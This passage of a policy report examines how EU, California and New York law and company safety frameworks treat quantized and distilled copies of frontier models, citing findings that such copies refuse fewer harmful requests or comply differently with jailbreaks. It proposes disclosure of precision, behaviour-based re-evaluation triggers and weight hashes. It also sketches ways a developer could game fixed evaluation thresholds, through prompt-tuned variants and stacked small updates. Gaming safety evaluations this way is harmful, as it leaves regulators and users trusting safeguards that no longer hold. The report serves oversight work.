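Another company that modifies the model becomes legally responsible as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the two models are the same size, this roughly means a third as much training data as the original.

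DeepSeek's distilled 70B model shows how high this limit is. DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on about 805,000 examples. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would use about 8 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the 15 trillion that Meta used. Yet the distilled model behaved noticeably less safely than Llama in several tests. Ordinary quantization uses even less computation, so a company that only quantizes and hosts someone else's model will almost never reach the limit.

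The one-third figure is officially only a guide, so a company might still become a provider through a modification that used little compute but greatly increased the risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third limit. A host that read this would reasonably conclude that it has no duty to test a 4-bit build.

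### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", which leaves unclear whether a 4-bit copy qualifies.

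The original version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, could cover a company that spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model, even if the student model was much smaller, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026, the governor signed amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The amendments removed the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

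New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The State Senate's official text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A quantized copy of such a model probably still counts, because its weights come from the same training. A distilled model trained separately with 10²⁴ operations doesn't seem to count, however capable its teacher was, because the text doesn't add the teacher's training operations to the student's total.

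Neither state requires a report to give the model's precision. The basic report includes details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a model is modified enough to need a new report. In practice, companies decide for themselves whether the quantized copies they make need one.

New York's Department of Financial Services could narrow this discretion by defining "substantially modified". It has broad powers to write rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A company could violate this ban if it knew its 4-bit version had lost important safeguards but presented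 the 16-bit results as covering it. Penalties for large developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

No regulator is publicly known to have applied any of these rules to a quantized or distilled version. The rules are new, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how regulators will interpret them.

### What triggers a new evaluation at the companies

Company policies mostly concern whether a model has become more capable. Of the three compared here, only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions distillation and quantization. It does so in a presumption that variants of a model below the "High" threshold need no extra safeguards. The April 2025 version also calls for a new assessment when a change in deployment, such as releasing the weights, means the old one no longer applies.

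Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for another risk assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports. The company promises further analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report. Neither condition mentions compression or distillation.

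In 2024, Google aimed to test its models again after a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or after three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's thresholds were a fourfold increase or six months. Quantization wouldn't have triggered those rules, and it probably doesn't trigger the new ones.

A policy that checks only for new capabilities would miss a quantized copy that is more dangerous because it refuses fewer harmful requests. This matters most for a model that is already above a capability threshold and relies on safeguards.

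### Naming the tested configuration

Ferrara makes the simplest proposal, which is that every evaluation should state the precision and configuration of the model tested. Regulators already rely on these evaluations, and a certificate that omits the precision may describe a model that nobody uses. Ferrara says this is a small request that would take little effort, which seems right, since the engineers who run the test already know the settings.

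The statement would have to be more detailed than "8-bit" to be useful. Two 8-bit cache formats had very different effects on Qwen2.5 7B's refusals, so a company should name the format and say whether it applies to the weights, the activations or the cache. A company that serves several builds would need to list each one and update the list when it changes processors.

Companies might object that this reveals trade secrets, since a competitor who knew that a service ran at 4 bits could better estimate its costs. But Together AI already publishes this information for the models it hosts. California lets companies remove trade secrets from their published reports if they describe and justify the removal and keep the full version for five years, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's act has the same exception. A company with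 a good reason for secrecy could leave the information out of its public report and still give it to the regulator.

Because disclosure alone doesn't make a variant safe, Ferrara also wants developers to give quantized builds tests that require long, open-ended answers in several languages. This takes more work than adding a line to a system card, but much less than repeating a laboratory study of biological risk.

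### Triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Example of a change | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
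| Component | A new system prompt, filter, router or tool | Record and disclose the change by a deadline |

They offer thresholds only as illustrations. Suppose a shift of 5 percentage points in refusals triggered a full evaluation. Mistral 7B with a 4-bit cache would not reach that threshold, because its refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points, but its changed answers on 12% of requests might count as drift. Kaya's 4-bit Llama build would need a full evaluation even though it became more cautious, because its rate of compliance with jailbreaks fell by 10.3 points. A regulator might reasonably want a stricter threshold for lost refusals than for new ones.

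Precision also isn't on the scheme's list of components, so a company would have to report quantizing a model to 4 bits only if doing so measurably changed the model's behaviour, and it would have to run the tests to find out. Adding precision to the list would fix this gap.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tackled a related question for the Commission's research service, in a study that doesn't represent the Commission's own position. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, consider when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one. They list quantization, pruning and distillation among the changes that can affect behaviour. One of their measures compares individual answers and corrects for agreement by chance:

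similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two versions that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²/3) even if their answers were unrelated. If they actually agree 95% of the time, their similarity score is (0.95 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.86. A regulator could treat a version that scores below a chosen threshold as a new model.

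Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer another measure, which adds up the changes in a model's level on several broad abilities. This suits a law about general-purpose models, but it could show almost no difference for a quantized copy that had lost many of its refusals. They recognise that a model's propensities can change while its capabilities stay the same, and leave a measure of both for future work. They set no threshold because they consider that a policy choice.

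A company could game any fixed threshold by tuning a variant to do well on the known prompts while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they don't expect this to solve the problem completely. A company could also stay under a 5-point limit by making three updates that each lower the score by 4 points, for a total drop of 12. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require companies to compare each update with the version that passed the last full evaluation, not just with the previous update.

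### File codes and secure hardware

A company could also identify the exact version it tested. Replicate already labels each version it hosts with a content hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. If a developer published such a code in its system card, anyone with the weights could check whether they had the tested version. The code wouldn't reveal the precision or anything else about the model, which should ease worries about trade secrets.

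For a closed model, customers would still have to trust the company to run the files it named. Secure hardware could provide a signed statement that the running weights have the same code as the one listed in the card. The EU Code mentions such hardware, but only for protecting unreleased weights from theft. Cai and colleagues found that using the hardware barely slowed a busy server, though moving a service with thousands of processors to it could still be expensive.

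A matching code would prove only that the files are the same. It wouldn't cover the system prompt, filters or cache settings unless the company included them in the signed statement. A harmless change to a file would also produce a new code, so the company would need a way to record such changes without repeating every test.

### Weights that anyone can quantize

These proposals work best for companies that run their own models. Abraham and Bucknall say theirs applies most directly to hosted services, and they leave extending it to open weights for later. Once a developer has released the weights, thousands of people can make their own builds, and neither the EU's one-third limit nor the American laws would normally make them responsible for testing those builds.

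The original developer could test the most common formats before release. The Commission's guidelines offer some support for this. They move responsibility to another company after a very large modification, partly because the original developer couldn't have foreseen the effects. But a developer can foresee that people will convert a popular open model to 4 bits. The EU Code also calls for developers to test models under the conditions in which they expect people to use them. A regulator could therefore ask the developer of a large open model to test one or two popular 4-bit formats, but not every version that other people might make.

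Hosts are easier to regulate than volunteers because they are identifiable businesses that choose the builds they sell. A rule requiring them to disclose each build's precision and whether anyone has tested it for safety would cost them little. A testing rule would be much harder to enforce against an anonymous person who uploads a file. But sites such as Hugging Face could ask uploaders to state which original model they used, how they quantized it, and whether they trained it further.
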